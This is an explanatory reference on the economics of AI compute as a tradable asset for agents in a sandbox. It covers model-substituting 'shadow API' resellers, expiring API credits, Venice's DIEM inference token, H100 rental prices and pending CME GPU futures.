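A customer who requests an expensive model through a reseller can't see which model wrote the answer. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how often these resellers, which they call "shadow APIs", deliver what they advertise. They looked for the services in the published code of research papers, starting with two 2024 conferences and then searching other projects for each service's address. They identified 17 services, which researchers had used in 187 papers. Individuals who disclosed no clear identity ran 15 of the 17.

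Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues audited three of the 17 services, chosen for their popularity, accessibility and range of models. They sent requests for eight models to each service, for 24 combinations in total, and compared the answers with those from the official APIs. Qian's summary of the study wrongly implies that they tested all 17 services.

The largest gap was for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model answered 83.82% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through the official API, but about 37% through each of the three resellers. On a legal reasoning test, the resellers scored 40 to 43 percentage points below the official API. The gaps were much smaller on mathematics and science questions, where one service lagged the official APIs by an average of 2.64 points and the other two by 6.46 and 9.81.

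Zhang and colleagues used a fingerprinting tool called LLMmap to identify which models were answering. It sends a fixed set of questions and compares the style of the answers with a database of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases (45.83%), the closest match was not the advertised model. Another three matched the advertised model, but their answers differed more than usual from the official version's.

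In six of the 11 failures, the closest match was a weaker model, such as a small open model in place of GPT-4o mini. In four, it was a larger or newer model from the same company, and in the last it was a different version of the advertised one. A reseller has no obvious reason to cheat by supplying a better model, so some of these mismatches may be due to mistakes by the tool or careless routing.

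Two of the six weaker matches are also doubtful. Requests for GPT-5 at two services produced answers that looked like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Yet the services' accuracy on a mathematics competition was only 2 to 8 points below that of the official GPT-5, and a model that small should do far worse. Either the fingerprint was wrong, or the services sent different requests to different models.

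All three services passed the fingerprint test for Gemini 2.5 Flash but still failed the medical and legal questions badly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers used the real model but turned off or reduced its reasoning to save money. A buyer who checks only the model's identity could miss this. Some performance tests also barely distinguish a substitute from the real model. On graduate-level science questions, Qwen2.5-7B, the open model that seemed to be replacing GPT-4o mini at one service, scored 42.93%, against 44.61% for GPT-4o mini. The difference was clearer on competition mathematics, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.33% and GPT-4o mini scored 14.44%.

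Paying more did not seem to buy a better service. One service charged about seven times the official price for an older Gemini model, and another charged 9% above the official price for the GPT-4o mini that looked like Qwen, so the deep discounts that Qian and Okta report are not universal. Across the 24 cases, Zhang and colleagues found no relation between price and loss of accuracy. They consider this a direct refutation of the idea that expensive resellers are more faithful. That seems too strong, because the regression used so few cases and explained only 15% of the variation.

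They compare the situation to a "market for lemons", where sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. Buyers then offer only what an average product is worth, so sellers of good products leave.

### How reliable the checks are

Zhang and colleagues also measured the error rates of their methods. They set up six test services, three that supplied the advertised model and three that secretly supplied another. Besides LLMmap, they tried Model Equality Testing, a statistical test of whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution.

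| Method | Honest services that it wrongly flagged | Substitutions that it missed |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 3.00% | 5.00% |
| Model Equality Testing | 4.67% | 18.67% |

If half of all sellers substitute models, about 5% of those who pass LLMmap would still be cheating, compared with about 16% of those who pass Model Equality Testing. Real resellers are probably harder to catch than the test services, because they can mix genuine and substitute answers, use a model trained to imitate the advertised one, or switch models after passing a test. Zhang and colleagues recommend asking at least 24 fingerprinting questions before using a service, then running statistical and benchmark tests, and then repeating checks every day or every few thousand requests. These checks cost little for a company that spends $100,000 on access, but they could cost more than a $5 purchase.

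Even a reseller that supplies the right model could charge for more tokens than it used. Customers can count the tokens in the answers they receive, but with many models they also pay for reasoning they never see. Qian adds that resellers often switch between accounts, which destroys the provider's temporary record of earlier text (its cache), so customers pay full price for material that would otherwise be nearly free. Outsiders can't easily tell this waste from deliberate overcharging.

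For token counts, Zhang and colleagues measured only how much they varied. They asked each service the same questions repeatedly and made 48 comparisons with the official APIs. The counts varied more than twice as much as the official ones in 10 comparisons and less than 0.8 times as much in another 10, possibly because a reseller was cutting answers short. Erratic counts are a reason for suspicion, but they don't show whether a customer paid for tokens that no model produced.

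In an early test with GPT-5, the three services delivered between 36% and 52% of the value that the official API did, measured at official token prices. This rough figure combines the problems, and Zhang and colleagues include it only for context, not as a basis for their conclusions. Taken literally, it would mean that q, the share of value lost to fakes and misdescribed goods, is between 0.48 and 0.64. The fingerprint results suggest a lower q for many models, and a careful buyer could reduce it further by testing.

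A customer of the official API avoids most of this uncertainty, because the company that runs the model also issues the credit. For open models, special hardware that certifies what software a server is running may allow trustworthy checks on resellers. Until such checks are common, an agent that bought the use of a model from another agent inside a sandbox would face the same uncertainty.

### Holding a balance

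Official API credits are denominated in dollars. $100 of Anthropic credit buys $100 worth of usage at Anthropic's current list prices, so it buys more usage if those prices fall. The balance keeps its dollar value from day to day, so d in the formula for k is close to zero, but any credit left at expiry is lost. In the OpenAI forum thread *Expired Credits Are Unacceptable and Bad Customer Policy*, a customer reports losing more than $1,000 this way and quotes OpenAI's support staff as saying that they could not restore the credits and that the company did not send warnings before expiry.

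A claim could instead promise a number of tokens from a model of a given capability. Its holder loses out when model use gets cheaper. The research institute Epoch AI has estimated that the price of a fixed level of capability falls by a median of 50 times a year. At that rate, a claim worth $10 today would be worth 20 cents in a year. The continuous daily loss is

d = ln(50) / 365 ≈ 0.011, or about 1.1% a day.

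A 30-day wait at the sandbox boundary would take about 27% of the claim's value, while a holder of dollar-denominated credit would lose nothing.

The rate of decline depends heavily on the task and the level of performance, but the daily loss is less sensitive to it than one might expect:

| Price fall over a year | Loss per day | Value left after 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.6% | 94% |
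| 50 times | 1.1% | 90% |
| 1,000 times | 1.9% | 83% |

Real prices move in jumps when a company cuts its list price or a competitor releases a cheaper model, so a claim may hold its value for weeks and then lose half of it overnight. A claim on whichever model is currently best would probably lose value more slowly, because companies set new prices for new models.

Unofficial resellers sell balances in both forms and in others. The seller with 881 users offered token packages and monthly plans that limited requests but not tokens. With any of these, the customer also depends on the reseller staying in business. Of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues identified, four had closed by the time the paper was finished.

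### A range for k

A single k for API credits would be misleading because the losses depend so much on direction. The ranges below are this reference's own estimates, measured against the official dollar price.

| Route | Estimated k |
|---|---|
| Buying official credit outside and using it inside | 0.95 to 1 |
| Selling a balance to someone else within the terms | 0 |
| Exporting honestly bought credit through unofficial resale | 0.05 to 0.3 |

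The estimate for import assumes that payment and platform fees come to no more than 5%. Official credit has almost no risk of being fake and loses no value from day to day, and the customer can spend it within seconds. The top of the range for unofficial export assumes that the holder sells directly to users at a 70% discount, with no other costs. The bottom assumes that users pay 10 cents on the dollar and a reseller keeps half. These resale prices already reflect buyers' doubts about quality, so deducting q would count that loss twice. The estimate also leaves out the chance that the provider finds out and cancels the entire balance.

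The result of exporting by use is harder to estimate because it depends on the market for whatever the agent makes, and the credit is only one of the costs of making it.

Suppose a trader brings in another asset with a k of 0.95, sells it for sandbox currency, and uses that to buy model access to resell outside at a k of 0.2. The product is 0.19, so the trade is profitable only if the price of model access inside, measured in the other asset, is less than 19% of its outside price. A sandbox could therefore have a severe glut of inference before this trade began to reduce it.

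Most of this loss would disappear if a provider let customers transfer balances to one another and confirmed each transfer on its own servers. Buyers would know that the credit was genuine, and honest sellers would not have to compete with fakes, so k could be close to 1 in both directions. This requires no new technology. Under its terms, OpenAI can change them at any time by posting a revised version on its website.

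## DIEM, a tradable token that pays for inference every day

Venice is an AI company that sells access to more than 100 models through an app and an API. It has issued DIEM, a crypto token (a transferable unit recorded on a blockchain). Anyone who stakes a DIEM (deposits it in a contract) gets $1 of Venice API credit every day until they withdraw the token. DIEM holders can sell their tokens to anyone, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to transfer credits. DIEM is a working example of compute credit built for trade between agents, since Venice wants capacity to "move between agents, bots, and applications".

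### Minting, staking and burning

Venice has two tokens, both on Base, a blockchain built on Ethereum. The older one, VVV, dates from January 2025, and holders can stake it to earn newly issued VVV. At first, staking also gave them a share of Venice's daily computing capacity. Venice's founder, Erik Voorhees, says in Head Topics' *Venice Token Continues to Attract Capital, but Criticism Persists* that this share varied too much for people who needed inference over time. Venice replaced the share with DIEM on 20 August 2025.

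The rules in Venice's documentation work like this:

1. A holder stakes VVV and receives the same amount of sVVV, which is a receipt for it.
2. The holder locks some sVVV and mints (creates) DIEM. The amount of sVVV needed for each DIEM, known as the mint rate, rises with the supply of DIEM.
3. The minter keeps the DIEM or sells it on a public exchange. People who want DIEM but not VVV can buy it there and skip the first two steps.
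4. The owner stakes the DIEM and spends $1 a day per token at Venice's ordinary prices. Any unused credit disappears at midnight UTC, when the next day's allowance arrives.
5. An owner who wants to sell a staked DIEM must first unstake it, which takes a day. A minter who wants the locked VVV back must burn (destroy) the same amount of DIEM and then wait seven days.

Own Your Mind's *DIEM*, an analysis of blockchain data by a writer who owns some of the token, gives the formula for the mint rate:

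mint rate = 90 × e^(2(S/T)³)

S is the current supply and T is a target, originally 38,000. Minting one DIEM took 90 sVVV at the start, about 120 at a supply of 20,000 and about 665 at the target. The target discourages further minting but doesn't cap it. Supply, including 10,000 DIEM that Venice minted for itself, passed 30,000 within hours of the launch.

Minting costs less than it appears from these numbers, because the minter still owns the VVV and keeps 80% of its staking yield, while Venice takes the other 20%. In April 2026, Own Your Mind valued the roughly 685 sVVV then needed at $6,030 and put the yield at 20% to 30%. The minter therefore gave up about $240 to $360 a year in yield for at most $365 of credit, and could not sell the VVV if its price fell.

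A minter who sells the DIEM has to buy another one to get the VVV back. Someone who minted and sold at about $340 in February 2026 would have had to pay $1,651 in early November, the price on Coinbase's *About Diem*. Own Your Mind warns of a short squeeze, in which a rising price makes these minters rush to buy DIEM back, which pushes the price up further. But the rules set no deadline for buying back, so minters can wait, whereas an ordinary short seller may have to return a borrowed asset at a bad time.

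Only people with locked VVV can burn DIEM in exchange for VVV. For everybody else, a DIEM is worth the credit it provides and whatever the next buyer will pay.

### How an agent gets an API key

An agent can get a Venice API key without a person's help if it controls a wallet on Base, which is a secret cryptographic key that can move tokens. The process in Venice's *Autonomous Agent API Key Creation* is:

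1. The agent buys VVV on an exchange that runs on the blockchain, and stakes it. Any amount above zero is enough, plus a little ether for transaction fees.
2. It requests a short piece of text from Venice's server, which expires after 15 minutes.
3. It signs the text with the wallet's secret key, which proves that it controls the staked VVV.
4. It sends back the signature and the wallet's address, and the server returns an API key.

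The new key can't pay for anything until the account has a balance. A holder needs at least 0.1 staked DIEM, which cost about $165 in early November and provides ten cents of credit a day. The guide's advice to stake more VVV for a bigger allowance is out of date, because Venice ended that arrangement in August 2025 and agents now need to stake DIEM itself. The guide lists the contract calls for staking VVV, but Venice directs users to a web dashboard to stake DIEM, so an unattended agent may need extra software for that step. The agent could instead pay for each request in a stablecoin.

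### A storable claim on a perishable service

A DIEM token provides a dollar of inference credit each day for as long as Venice honours it, but each day's credit expires within 24 hours. An agent that holds one DIEM and does nothing for a month keeps the token but loses $30 of inference. Prepaid dollar credit is better for occasional use because, according to Venice's *VVV & DIEM*, it never expires.

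If a review at the sandbox boundary holds up a DIEM for ten days, the owner misses $10 of credit, or 0.6% of the early-November price. Buyers can check that the token is real by looking up the contract that issued it. For small trades, this reference estimates a retention factor of 0.95 to 0.99 in both directions. Most of the loss comes from exchange fees and the trade's effect on the price. The estimate leaves out the risk that the price falls during the wait.

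The daily allowance has no resale market of its own. An owner can create an API key with a daily spending limit, and could rent out part of the allowance by giving that key to another agent, if Venice's terms permit it. Otherwise, the owner can earn money from the allowance only by using it to make something to sell.

Prices inside a sandbox could therefore behave differently for the token and the allowance. If agents have too many DIEM, they can sell some outside, which sets a minimum for the token's price. If they have too much unused allowance at 11 p.m. UTC, they should accept almost any payment for it, because it will be worthless in an hour. Inference might become cheap every evening and expensive again after midnight, unless agents learn to save less urgent work for the end of the day. This follows from the rules, but nobody has published prices that would confirm it.

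### What one DIEM is worth

DIEM resembles a perpetuity, an asset that makes the same payment every year forever. If the holder uses a share u of the allowance and wants a yearly return of r, the most that the holder should pay is

V = 365 × u / r

At a required return of 25%, a DIEM is worth $1,460 to someone who uses the whole allowance and $876 to someone who uses 60% of it. The formula counts a dollar of credit as a dollar of cash, which is reasonable only for a holder who would otherwise have bought that much inference from Venice.

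The table shows the return buyers got from the credit alone, based on prices from Own Your Mind, Coinbase and the price tracker CoinGecko's *DIEM Price*.

| Date | Price | Return at full use | Return at 60% use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 November 2025 (record low) | $80.54 | 453% | 272% |
| 12 February 2026 | about $340 | 107% | 64% |
| Late April 2026 | about $1,082 | 34% | 20% |
| Late July 2026 | about $1,617 | 23% | 14% |
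| 9 September 2026 (record high) | $2,555.65 | 14% | 9% |
| Early November 2026 | $1,650.79 | 22% | 13% |

DIEM's price is a poor measure of the price of inference. It rose almost 32-fold in less than ten months, while a DIEM provided the same $1 of credit a day. Even if holders had gone from using a tenth of their credit to using all of it, that would explain only a tenfold rise. Most of the change must have come from buyers accepting a lower return from the credit, whether because they trusted Venice more or because they hoped to resell at a profit.

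The value of u is unknown. Own Your Mind found that holders had staked 29,340 DIEM in April, or 77% of the supply. Unstaked tokens provide no credit, so average use across all DIEM could not have exceeded 77%, and it may have been lower because stakers don't necessarily spend their allowance. Venice's stated capacity at the time was 18,148 DIEM a day. If that was a hard limit, holders could have used no more than 62% of the credit on staked tokens. Own Your Mind notes that Venice had not explained how it handled the shortfall, and that the capacity figure might refer to something else.

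Cheaper inference could also reduce u. If the cost of a task falls from $1 a day to ten cents, an agent that only does that task will waste 90% of its allowance. To use all of it, the agent would have to do more work or move to a more expensive model. Venice could also raise its prices, so $1 would buy less.

### What the return pays for

A return of 22% is high for a claim denominated in dollars, and part of it compensates for the risk that Venice fails. The early-November price is close to what a buyer would pay if they used the full allowance, wanted a 10% return from a safe claim and thought Venice had about a 12% chance of failing in any year. Blockworks' *Venice Token Token Transparency Filing* reports that Venice had about 45 employees in July 2026, had become profitable earlier that year and had annualised revenue above $70 million. At list prices, the DIEM staked in April entitled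 holders to $10.7 million of inference a year, about 15% of that revenue. A critic quoted by Head Topics pointed out that Venice must provide this inference without receiving new cash for it. Token holders have no claim on the company's revenue or treasury.

Venice can also change the terms. According to Blockworks, it makes all decisions about the tokens, and holders have no vote. Tokenomist, which tracks token supplies, reported that Venice was raising the DIEM target from 38,000 to 40,000 by 14 September. Own Your Mind's *Minting DIEM is about to get cheaper* (2026) explained that a higher target lowers the amount of VVV needed to mint DIEM. At a supply of 37,000 DIEM, that amount falls from about 570 sVVV to 438 under the formula.

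The new supply that should hurt existing holders didn't arrive. CoinGecko listed 37,333 DIEM in late July, and Coinbase listed 36,838 in early November. A likely reason is that VVV had become much more expensive. The 685 sVVV a minter needed in April were worth about $6,000. At the November supply, a minter needed only about 430, but these would have cost nearly $9,000 at $20.88 each, the 17 November price in CoinMarketCap's *Latest Venice Token (VVV) Price Analysis* (2026).

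Thin trading is another risk. Coinbase's early-November page showed $654,900 of trading in 24 hours and $20.05 million over 30 days. It showed only 24 traders in a day, but DEX Screener's *Diem* listed 356 in a single pool at another time, so the Coinbase count probably omits some markets. That pool held $23,797 of the stablecoin USDC when DIEM cost $1,977, so selling 12 DIEM at that price would have taken nearly all of it.

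Buyers who expect the price to rise may settle for less credit per dollar. Someone who wants 25% a year and expects a 10% price rise needs only 15% from the credit, and could justify paying $2,433. But the credit stays at $1 a day, so the price can keep rising only if later buyers accept less and less credit per dollar.

### How a price shock could travel

If agents in a sandbox can hold DIEM and suddenly need more inference, they would bid up its price in the sandbox's currency. Traders would then buy DIEM on public exchanges to sell to the agents, raising the outside price. An extra $1,000 of inference a day would take 1,000 DIEM, which cost $1.65 million in early November, about two and a half times the average daily trading volume of the previous month. An increase in demand that an AI provider would consider small could therefore move the price a lot.

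An agent with access to dollars can buy ordinary Venice credit at face value. Once holders are using their whole daily allowance, more demand for inference doesn't increase the allowance each DIEM provides. That demand should raise DIEM's price much further only if buyers accept a lower return, or if the sandbox admits DIEM but excludes dollars and ordinary credit.

There is some weak evidence for this direction. Bankless, a crypto publication, reported in May 2026 that projects were stockpiling DIEM to supply their own inference. BanklessTimes' *Venice Token (VVV) Price Jumps as US Bans Anthropic Fable for Foreigners* (2026) linked a 40% rise in VVV from its low that week to new limits on access to a leading model. The rise is a plausible response to scarcer inference, but it was in VVV, not DIEM, and the timing alone doesn't establish the cause. No public data separates agents' purchases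 of DIEM from investors' purchases.

In the other direction, a crypto sell-off makes DIEM cheaper for agents that have yet to buy. With a required return of 20%, tying up $1,651 in a DIEM, which provides $1 of credit a day, costs about 90 cents a day. If the price falls by 30%, a new buyer's daily cost is about 63 cents. Existing holders still receive $1 a day, but their tokens are worth less, so an agent that was relying on selling them to pay for something else may have to cut back. Venice's price per request doesn't change.

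DIEM's price has at times moved differently from the wider crypto market. On one day in autumn 2026, Coinbase showed it down about 12% when the wider market had fallen 2%. Another Coinbase page from that autumn showed DIEM down 14% over a month, while other tokens on Base fell by an average of 40%. In November, CryptoPotato's *3 Reasons Why This AI-Related Cryptocurrency is Up 20% in a Week* reported that VVV had gained about 20% while bitcoin and ether lost more than 10%.

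The link with VVV looks stronger. The Merkle's *Venice (VVV) Just Hit a New All-Time High of $25.35* dates VVV's peak to 9 September, and DIEM reached its record high the same day. In late July, direct trades between VVV and DIEM made up nearly two-fifths of the daily DIEM trading that CoinGecko recorded. If VVV falls against the dollar and its rate against DIEM stays the same, traders can buy DIEM with VVV and sell it elsewhere for dollars at a profit, which lowers DIEM's dollar price too.

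A shock to VVV can be unrelated to inference. CryptoPotato cites data showing that ten addresses control more than 90% of the circulating VVV. Some of these addresses may be contracts that hold tokens for many people, such as Venice's staking contract, so the figure probably overstates the concentration. Even so, if a few large holders sold VVV, the price agents pay for DIEM could change while demand for inference stayed the same.

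## GPU hours, rental price indices and compute futures

An agent that needs a language model can get inference through API credits or DIEM, or rent a GPU by the hour and run an open model on it. Most published rental prices are for Nvidia's H100, whose successor is the B200. A rented GPU can do almost any computing job, so GPU hours have more potential buyers than credit with a single AI company. But they are harder to hold than credit, and one hour may be worth much less than another on the same kind of chip.

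### What an hour on a GPU includes

A customer who rents a GPU gets temporary control of a machine in somebody else's data centre, and the machine's performance depends on more than the chip. Training a large model takes many chips that constantly exchange results, so a slow network leaves them idle. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an efficiency of 87% to 93%, depending on the size of the transfer, when eight H100s in one server combined their results. A chip also slows down when it overheats, and other customers' jobs may compete for the same machine.

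Location matters because distant data centres respond more slowly and some customers can't send their data abroad. Reliability matters too, since providers offer limited compensation for failures. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives credits worth 10% to 25% of the monthly fee, according to *A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* (2026), an unreviewed preprint.

The type of rental contract can affect the price more than any of these factors. A customer can rent on demand, reserve a machine for months, or take an interruptible machine that the provider may reclaim at short notice. *Spotlight* (2026) compared H100 prices at AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure in June 2026. On-demand machines averaged $10.08 an hour, 3.5 times the $2.87 average for interruptible ones.

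### Rental prices from 2024 to 2026

H100s are expensive to rent from the big three clouds. *AquiLLM* (2026) checked providers' websites in September 2026 and found on-demand prices of $7 to $11 an hour at AWS and Azure, compared with about $2 to $3.50 at specialist providers such as RunPod. Online marketplaces can be even cheaper. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) found an H100 for $1.87 an hour on one marketplace, Vast.ai, and prices within 7% of that on five others.

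*A Defaultable-Commodity Framework* gives earlier prices as marketplace medians calculated by Silicon Data, which tracks GPU rents. Spheron, which rents out GPUs, cites the research firm SemiAnalysis for the price of one-year contracts and lists its own price for late November 2026.

| Date | Type of rental | H100 price per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2024 | Marketplace median | $2.58 |
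| Second half of 2025 | Marketplace median | $1.95 |
| October 2025 | One-year contract | $1.70 |
| March 2026 | One-year contract | $2.35 |
| June 2026 (publication date) | Vast.ai marketplace | $1.87 |
| June 2026 | Big three clouds, interruptible | $2.87 |
| June 2026 | Big three clouds, on demand | $10.08 |
| September 2026 | RunPod, on demand | $1.99 to $3.49 |
| 28 November 2026 | Spheron, on demand | $2.65 |

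The rows don't form one continuous series, but prices can be compared within each type of rental. The marketplace median fell by 24% in a year, and then the one-year price rose by 38% in five months. An older chip can evidently become more expensive when demand is high enough.

Silicon Data also publishes a daily index for the B200. In August 2026, 杨 reported in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本* that training demand and tight supply were still influencing B200 rents.

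Marketplace prices appear close to the cost of owning a chip. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* estimates that cost at $1.89 an hour for an H100, assuming an eight-chip server costs $400,000 and keeps 10% of its value. The estimate spreads the cost over every hour of the year. An owner who found customers for only 70% of those hours would need to charge up to $2.70 per hour sold to break even.

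### Why the usual forward-price rule fails

If a GPU hour goes unsold, the owner can't sell it later but still has to pay for the chip and the building.

This breaks the usual link between a commodity's spot price, for delivery now, and its forward price, which two parties agree today for delivery later. *Energy price risk management* sets out the rule for crude oil:

forward price = U + UrT + C

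U is today's price, r the interest rate, T the time until delivery and C the cost of storage, insurance and spoilage. For example, if oil costs $70 a barrel, interest is 5% and a year's storage costs $3, the forward price should be $76.50. If somebody offers $80 for delivery in a year, a trader can borrow $70, buy a barrel, store it, deliver it and keep $3.50 after interest and storage. As traders compete to do this, the profit disappears.

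Suppose a GPU hour costs $2 today and somebody offers $3 for an hour next December. A trader can't buy an hour today and deliver it in December, so today's price doesn't cap the forward price. The same is true of electricity, which is too expensive to store in bulk for this kind of trade.

Forward prices then depend mainly on what people expect. *The Quantum Internet (Technical Version)* (2025), which considers selling time on quantum computers, values a prepaid future hour at its future spot price, discounted at the risk-free interest rate. If everyone knew an hour would cost $3 in a year and the interest rate were 5%, they would pay about $2.85 for it today.

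Nobody knows what compute will cost in the future, and the forward price may include a risk premium. Buyers who fear a shortage might pay more than the price they expect, while owners with loans to repay might accept less. *Unifying the theory of storage and the risk premium* (2020) reviews attempts to measure this premium for electricity. Two studies of the German market found it positive on average, but other work found it negative for most contracts. So even a well-functioning market in compute forwards wouldn't reveal exactly what traders expected compute to cost.

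Xing (2026), in *AI Token Futures Market*, considers electricity the closest existing commodity to AI inference, and cites research that found power prices have reached more than 100 times their normal level. Compute prices may spike less, because a power grid has to match supply and demand at every moment, whereas a training job can often wait until night or run in another country. But chips become outdated, so an H100 hour next year will probably face competition from better chips, while a megawatt-hour will be as useful as it is today.

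A long lease partly replaces storage. Somebody who rents a GPU for a year controls its December hours, but can sell them separately only if the contract allows subletting. When it does, the price of a year's lease should stay fairly close to the combined price of twelve monthly leases. A brief shortage can still raise the price of the next hour.

### A model for pricing future GPU hours

*A Defaultable-Commodity Framework* replaces the storage rule with a schedule for how a chip loses value as newer ones arrive. It also allows for the risk that the provider fails to deliver. Slightly simplified, the forward price F is

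F = S × G + R − L

G is the expected value of the future hour, discounted to today. S is the probability that the provider survives until delivery, R is what the customer expects to recover if it doesn't, and L is the expected loss from outages.

The worked example prices an H100 hour in late 2024 for delivery two years later:

1. The starting price is the $2.58 marketplace median.
2. The H100 loses value at a continuous rate of 25% a year after the B200 appears. This brings the price down to $1.57.
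3. There is a 16% chance that the H100 will have reached a later stage of its life by then, at a price of $1.04. Weighting the two outcomes gives a G of $1.49.
4. Bond prices for the provider CoreWeave imply an S of about 0.87. With an R of 12 cents and an L of 4 cents, F is $1.37.

The full version also corrects for providers being more likely to fail when rents are low, but this changes the answer by less than 1%. Replacing CoreWeave with other providers gives prices from $1.37 to $1.45. Differences between types of rental market create more uncertainty, around 19%.

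The preprint tested the method on an older chip, the A100. Starting from a price of $3.00 in early 2023, the method predicted that the price would fall to $1.53 after three years. The actual median was $1.62, while simply assuming a 25% annual decline gave $1.42. The result is good, but it comes from a single test on one chip.

The H100 forecast now looks too low. It gives about $1.77 an hour for mid-2026, close to the Vast.ai price. But it predicts $1.49 for the end of the year, while RunPod's cheapest H100 cost $1.99 in September and Spheron charged $2.65 in November. Those companies may charge more than a marketplace median, so the size of the error is uncertain. The preprint attributes much of the H100's earlier price drop to oversupply, and a forecast based on a GPU's age can't predict when oversupply will turn into a shortage.

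### The CME contracts and their delay

A futures contract is a standardised forward contract traded on an exchange. In May 2026, CME Group, which runs some of the world's largest futures exchanges, announced a plan for compute futures with Silicon Data (CME Group, 2026). In August, it set a launch date of 5 October, pending regulatory review, for one contract on the H100 and another on the B200 (CME Group, 2026).

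Each contract covers 730 GPU hours, the average number of hours in a month. Both settle in cash, so nobody receives computing time. If a buyer agrees a price of $2.50 an hour and Silicon Data's index is $3.00 at settlement, the buyer receives 50 cents for each of the 730 hours, or $365. If the index is $2.00, the buyer pays $365. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*, expected AI developers to buy the contracts to limit their costs and data-centre operators to sell them to secure their income.

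How well futures protect a customer depends on how closely the customer's own rent follows the index. A hedge can fail to offset changes in that rent if the index tracks different capacity from what the customer uses, according to Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5*. Xing gives the standard formula. At the best hedge ratio, futures remove a share ρ² of the variance in cost, where ρ is the correlation between changes in the customer's price and in the futures price. They remove 72% of the variance when ρ is 0.85, but only 25% when it is 0.5.

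The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures, did not approve the contracts in time. In August it published its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026). US exchanges may list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation, so the index used for a cash-settled contract must reliably measure the underlying market.

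The CFTC's preliminary view was that compute might lack the interchangeable units, common standards and sufficient trading that traded commodities usually have. Buyers and sellers mostly agree on prices in private, and a few large companies may have enough market power to distort them. The CFTC expected most contracts to settle in cash at first, because delivering compute is difficult. It also raised the possibility of contracts on a volume of inference tokens instead of GPU hours.

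PYMNTS's *CFTC Prepares to Draft Rules for Trading Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) reports that the CFTC also asked about consumer protection and perpetual futures, which have no expiry date. Its chairman, Michael Selig, said America could not win the AI race without a robust derivatives market for compute. Baker Botts' *CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing of Compute Derivatives* (2026) gives 20 October as the deadline for comments, more than two weeks after CME's intended launch.

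CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, objected to the long review, given that Kalshi, a prediction-market exchange, already offered a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*). The Information's *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* then reported that CME would not have approval by early October.

Other exchanges have similar plans:

| Exchange | Index or preparation |
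|---|---|
| Intercontinental Exchange (ICE) | An index from Ornn, which says it uses only completed transactions |
| Architect | Bought an exchange that already had CFTC authorisation |
| Nodal Exchange | An index from Compute Desk that covers the H100's and B200's chip families |

Markets Media's *Compute Becomes Currency of the AI Age* describes the first two plans, and Li and colleagues describe the third. *The Basis of Intelligence* (2026), a review by the law firm Cahill dated 31 August, found that no compute future had received final CFTC approval or begun trading on a US exchange, although perpetual contracts were trading offshore. *A Defaultable-Commodity Framework* was therefore premature in saying in June that three regulated venues had already launched compute futures.

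By 29 October the CFTC had more than 100 responses, and exchanges were still preparing to launch (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). Less than a week earlier, Duffy had hoped for approval "sooner rather than later" (Basar, 2026, *CME on Track for Record Year*). The CFTC appears not to have given approval by early December 2026.

### Why cash-settled futures do not carry compute across

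Suppose a sandbox bars GPU hours from crossing its boundary, and an agent inside needs 730 hours in December. The agent's owner buys one futures contract covering 730 hours at $2.50 per hour. A shortage then raises the index to $4.00. The owner receives $1,095, but the agent has no more computing time. Even a thousand such contracts, covering 730,000 GPU hours, would not increase the sandbox's supply.

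Because the futures contract settles in cash, traders can't use it to keep the price of compute inside the sandbox close to the price outside. If compute is more expensive inside, a trader who buys futures receives no GPU hours to sell to the agents there. If it is cheaper inside, a trader who sells futures can't settle the contract by delivering hours bought in the sandbox. The cash may or may not be able to enter the sandbox.

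Information crosses much more easily. Agents could read the futures price within seconds and change what they charge. A seller with spare GPU hours might raise its price after the outside price rises, but if the hours can't leave the sandbox, competition from other sellers should bring the price back to what buyers inside will pay. The outside price has a lasting effect only if agents or the operator choose to use it, for example in contracts that set rents from Silicon Data's index. An error in the index, or successful manipulation of it, would then change prices inside the sandbox even if supply and demand there hadn't changed.

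If an operator already lets agents import GPU hours into the sandbox, futures prices could also help them decide when to reserve capacity. A high price for December, for example, would be a reason to reserve early. A physically settled contract would link the sandbox to the outside market more directly, because the seller would have to deliver actual hours, but the exchange would first have to define exactly what counts as delivery.

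### Reselling reserved capacity

Reservations are the most practical way to trade future GPU hours. *A Defaultable-Commodity Framework* mentions exchange-listed reservations, partly transferable reservations with large cloud providers, and round-the-clock trading on networks that pay hardware owners in crypto tokens. It excludes non-transferable contracts because arbitrage can't keep their prices consistent.

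AWS customers can resell reserved instances through its official Reserved Instance Marketplace. A reserved instance is a commitment to pay for a type of machine for one or three years at a lower rate, and a customer who no longer needs it can sell the remaining months to another. As of 2025, AWS kept 12% of the upfront price. Sellers had to have held the reservation for at least 30 days, with at least a month remaining, and they couldn't resell AWS's more flexible commitments, such as Savings Plans.

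If the remaining months sell for $10,000, the seller receives $8,800, so c in the formula for k is 0.12 before any other cost. This is far better than the unofficial market for API credits. AWS also confirms that the reservation exists and moves it to the buyer's account. But AWS decides what customers may resell, and some ways of renting its GPUs are excluded.

An agent could also sublet a machine without a marketplace by giving another agent access to it. The buyer would depend on the seller to keep paying the bill, and the provider's terms might forbid subletting.

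### Standard units and metering

Renters can check a GPU more easily than customers of an API reseller can check a model. They control the machine, so they can identify the chip and time a few standard tasks before starting their work. Somebody who buys an hour for next month can't run these checks before buying and has to rely on the seller's description.

A standard unit would help people compare different machines. In May 2026, CME and Silicon Data proposed a unit equal to one H100 hour of 16-bit arithmetic, with fixed coefficients for converting other chips. DataCanvas, a Chinese company, defines its unit as 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second for one hour. Li and colleagues include both in their survey of existing units, and found at least five public meanings for the term "standard compute unit" alone.

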